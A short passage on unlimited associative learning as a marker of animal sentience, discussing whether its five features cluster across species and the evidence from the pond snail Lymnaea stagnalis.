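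How much this matters in practice depends on how many animals are in between. Birch and colleagues predict that a species with one of the five features of UAL is more likely to have the others. If they are right, few living animals will have only some of the features, and even a blurred line will sort most species. If many animals have some features without the others, where to draw the line will depend partly on which features we care about. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that snails and slugs probably lack UAL, but the pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* can do second-order conditioning with tastes. Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested whether it can also learn about compound stimuli.
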